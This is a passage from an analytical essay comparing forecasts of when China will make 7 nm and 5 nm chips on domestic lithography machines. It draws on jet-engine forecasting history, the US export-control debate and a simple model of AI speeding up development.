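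The main reason to expect delay is that lithography machines improve through use, as the Spey and WS-10 engines did, and Chinese chipmakers have avoided using domestic ones. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. ASML worked so closely with TSMC that a TSMC director called them "one team". SMIC is a weaker partner because it has less experience telling whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or another step. Export controls on etching and measuring tools also limit where a Chinese EUV machine could be tested on 5 nm chips. Chinese suppliers, many of them university spin-offs, started far behind Zeiss and Trumpf, the German firms that make ASML's optics and lasers.

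Beijing is trying to remove the first obstacle. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware. But a factory can meet that quota with etching and deposition tools, and Chinese firms already have more than 40 percent of that market. They had 18 percent of the lithography market in 2025, mostly from machines for older chips and for packaging. An executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* called domestic lithography "still a blank spot".

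China's experience with the Spey suggests giving the most weight to hiring and to factory use, since documents, tools and samples were not enough.

### How much of the disagreement is wording

In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that lacking EUV put Chinese firms 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to PhoneArena's *CEO of chip company reveals how far behind China's chip making capabilities*. His estimate measures China's lag in 2024 and does not forecast when China will have EUV, though readers often take it to mean between 2034 and 2039. If China was 10 to 15 years behind in 2024 and advanced as fast as the West had, it would match the West of 2024 between 2034 and 2039, and reach the 5 nm production of 2020 four years sooner, between 2030 and 2035.

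Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully home-made DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast is compatible with the AI Futures Project's much later date of the late 2030s, because Low, Turner and Dean already rate the 2025 Chinese EUV prototype as roughly equal to ASML's demonstration tools, which were also pre-commercial. Patel's DUV forecast is harder to reconcile with theirs. It is stricter in requiring all parts to be Chinese, but does not require large-scale 7 nm production.

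In September 2026, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expected China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, and thought it unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The DUV range, 2028 to 2031, is earlier than any date in the June forecast. But the same analysts placed China about where ASML stood in 2004. From there ASML needed 11 years to make a machine capable of 7 nm chips, and TSMC needed three more to use such machines in volume. If China took as long, it would have its own 7 nm-capable machine in 2037 and make 7 nm chips on such machines in volume in 2040, later than Low, Turner and Dean expect.

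News reports of one UBS forecast differ by years. The headline of The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* covers only the period to 2030, while TrendForce's version runs to about 2036.

| Forecaster | Made | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's target, reported by Reuters | Dec 2025 | The EUV prototype makes chips | 2028 (insiders: 2030) |
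| Dylan Patel | Mar 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines; pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Chinese chip executives and academics (a proposal) | Mar 2026 | Stable 14 nm production; an all-Chinese 7 nm line in trial operation | By 2030 |
| Low, Turner and Dean | Jun 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines | 2032–38 |
| Low, Turner and Dean | Jun 2026 | Large-scale 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037–44 |
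| UBS | Sep 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–31 |
| UBS | Sep 2026 | An EUV machine | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Frank Rohmund, Zeiss | Sep 2026 | A home-made EUV machine | About 2041 |

Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip division, called 15 years a reasonable estimate of how long China will need to catch up with ASML in EUV, but said that China's progress was hard to measure (Kwon 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*). He also said that tighter DUV controls would only speed up Chinese innovation. As ASML's supplier, Zeiss gains if investors think China is far behind and if governments let ASML keep selling to China. Jo reports that experts in South Korea, who have less at stake, also doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

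Several chip executives and academics made the Chinese proposal in an article. Reuters' *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* (2026) lists the heads of the toolmaker Naura, the memory maker Yangtze Memory and the software firm Empyrean among them. Their most ambitious goal for 2030 is a trial line, so large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s. That is at the early end of the June forecast's range, so the Chinese executives and the American forecasters disagree by only a few years.

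Surveys and prediction markets have had the same trouble with definitions. In 2021 CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. "Competitive" means nearly matching the best foreign product, a standard that rises as ASML improves. The experts rated the shortage of skilled people as China's most important bottleneck, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to inspection machines combined. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* found serious weaknesses in nearly every kind of Chinese chipmaking tool, especially lithography and the tools that measure and inspect chips.

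The ambiguous question about a "fully functional" EUV machine came from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*, Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at the think tank RAND, explains two more questions put to a crowd of forecasters. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compares the crowd with a panel using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, discuss their reasons and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate on whether China could make advanced lithography equipment by 2026 and 2030, and stressed how little time was left. This is weak evidence that panels forecast better, because the 2030 deadline has not passed and the more sceptical group will usually be more accurate when a hard technology has a short deadline.

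### The production news of July 2026

Five weeks after the June forecast, The Information reported that a Chinese company was producing immersion DUV machines. ASML's market value fell by about $44 billion on the news. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* contrasted the report with the forecast under a headline saying that analysts had written off China's ambitions. The headline misquoted the forecast, which gave 2032 as the earliest date for large-scale production of 7 nm chips.

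Low, Turner and Dean had also allowed for most of the news. They knew SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine and that its makers hoped for mass production in 2027. They expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, first shipped in 2009. If the 2026 machines already match it, China is a year ahead of that schedule. Six years passed between the 1950i and ASML's 7 nm-capable model, and nine between the 1950i and TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those gaps to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than the original forecast of 2033 to 2036.

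The machines may also be further along than the first reports suggested. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered its first five, which are for 28 nm chips. But the factories are still checking whether they work on a production line. Tom's Hardware reports that they can reach 7 nm with multipatterning, though nobody has published their speed or how accurately they align one layer with another.

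By the forecasters' own definition, their forecast is wrong if China uses its own DUV machines for large-scale commercial 7 nm production before 2032, or has not done so by the end of 2038. It is also wrong if China uses its own EUV machines for 5 nm production before 2037, or has not done so by the end of 2044. However, they do not put a number on "large-scale", so their forecast shares some of the vagueness they criticise in others. They also do not say whether a production line counts if ASML machines print its hardest layers and Chinese machines print the rest.

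A fair test of the forecast might be whether China can make 10,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a month, with Chinese machines printing the finest layers. Three machines could provide the exposures at ASML's speed, and about ten could at a quarter of that speed. China plans to have built 25 by the end of 2027, so the number of machines alone would not prevent that output. The forecast will hold if the Chinese machines remain too inaccurate for multipatterning, and it could fail by 2030 if they do not.

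### How forecasts of Chinese engines turned out

Forecasts about Chinese jet engines are old enough to check. Collins and Erickson were right in September 2011 to doubt China's plan to build an airliner engine. The engine is still in flight testing. GE and its French partner may have needed as many as 2,000 engineers and 5,000 technicians for the CFM56, while the Chinese company planned to add 3,000 staff over five to eight years. They concluded that the Chinese engine was unlikely to be fully Chinese.

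They were less cautious about fighter engines. In June 2011 they estimated in their newsletter, China SignPost, that China would need roughly five to ten years, or until 2016 to 2021, to mass-produce first-rate turbofans for a stealth fighter.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials: J-10 with the WS-10 within the year | Mid-2000s | About 2020 | About 15 years too early |
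| China SignPost: first-rate stealth-fighter engines in volume by 2016–21 | 2011 | WS-10C on the J-20 in 2020–21; WS-15 unconfirmed in 2026 | About right for the WS-10C, at least 5 years too early for the WS-15 |
| Global Times: Chinese airliner engine around 2020 | 2011 | Still in testing | At least 6 years too early |
| Specialists quoted by the Gillis: little prospect of narrowing the gap soon | 2019 | WS-10C on the J-20 within two years | Too pessimistic |
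| Chinese engine executive: WS-15 in serial production | 2023 | Not visible on front-line aircraft in December 2026 | Unconfirmed, probably too early |

Chinese officials and state media made forecasts that were too early, mostly about when engines would first enter service and reach volume production. They assumed that production would soon follow once an engine ran or passed its tests. Outside specialists expected China to take longer than it did to put an adequate substitute into its best fighter, but China SignPost expected mass production of the best engine too soon. Forecasts that China would not soon equal the best foreign engine seem to have been about right.

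The median for other engine programmes, 29 years, would have predicted the WS-15 better than China SignPost's estimate did. Counted from a start in the 1990s, it gives 2019 to 2028. But that median uses China's own later record, which nobody had in 2011. Five forecasts are also too few to establish a pattern, and writers tend to quote forecasts that turned out badly.

If lithography follows the same pattern, Chinese factories will probably start using domestic machines sooner than outsiders expect but reach volume production later. They might print some 7 nm layers on these machines before 2030, just as they made 7 nm phone chips sooner than Washington expected, but still need until the mid-2030s to do it cheaply and in quantity. Chinese targets for 2028 and 2030 are probably several years too early.

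### What the dates are worth

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes a dispute over timing that makes these dates matter. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and supports strong controls. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the controls can work if progress takes a decade or longer.

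The case for controls is strongest if AI systems can soon do most AI research themselves. The side with more chips could then run more of these systems and improve its models faster, and the better models could speed up further research. A lead of a few months could grow, and the controls would only have to last until that process began. They would be worthwhile even if they led China to become self-sufficient in chips by 2040. This argument depends on a lead in AI becoming a lasting advantage. China's models have stayed within about seven months of the public American ones despite far less compute, so the lead has not yet grown in that way.

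If decisive progress is decades away, the controls could leave the United States worse off. China would by then have its own EUV machines, American and allied firms would have lost a large customer, and Washington could no longer threaten to cut China off. The law and economics centre adds that a China less dependent on Taiwanese chips might have less to lose from a war over Taiwan. On this view, a chokepoint works best once, and the United States should have saved it for a crisis. The AI Futures Project's dates offer this view some support. Low, Turner and Dean chose 2021 as a starting point mainly because Huawei, cut off from TSMC in September 2020, turned to domestic equipment makers. The controls may therefore have started the process that the project expects to end in 2044.

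Both sides tend to put the dividing line at about ten years, which looks too short for EUV. Ten years after the American rules of October 2022 is 2032, but the earliest date for EUV in the June forecast is 2037. China had also been pursuing self-sufficiency since 2006, so the threat would have weakened even if Washington had never used it.

The two sides disagree about how likely the decisive moment in AI is to come before the chokepoint ends. Suppose the benefit of being ahead at that moment is three times the harm a self-sufficient rival would do later. The controls are then worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the moment comes first. Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers within about two years, while others expect full automation only around 2040, about when China might have EUV machines in volume.

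### How AI could shorten the base rates

AI could also help China build the machines. An EUV machine depends on millions of lines of software, which coding programs can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run more of them. But engineers still have to make mirrors, run light sources for months and print wafers, and AI speeds up these steps much less. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

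new time = old time × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

The table applies this to the rows that match Chinese machines with ASML's, using a tenfold speed-up from 2025 onwards. The shares are invented.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | 7 nm DUV | 5 nm EUV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2033–36 | 2037–39 |
| A quarter | 2031–34 | 2034–36 |
| Half | 2029–31 | 2032–33 |

Even if AI did half the work instantly, EUV would still take until 2031 or 2032. These dates are probably too early, because AI did not make half of anyone's lithography work ten times faster in 2025. China's shortage of compute also limits how many AI engineers it could run at once. ASML can use the same AI tools, which would make it harder for China to match the best foreign machine.

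Rapid progress in AI would make a temporary lead in chips more valuable but also end it sooner. The gain in value would probably come first. AI cannot cut years from lithography development until it is good enough to do much of the engineering, and by then the side with more chips would already be running more AI. Chinese engineers would then still need several years of tests and factory trials.
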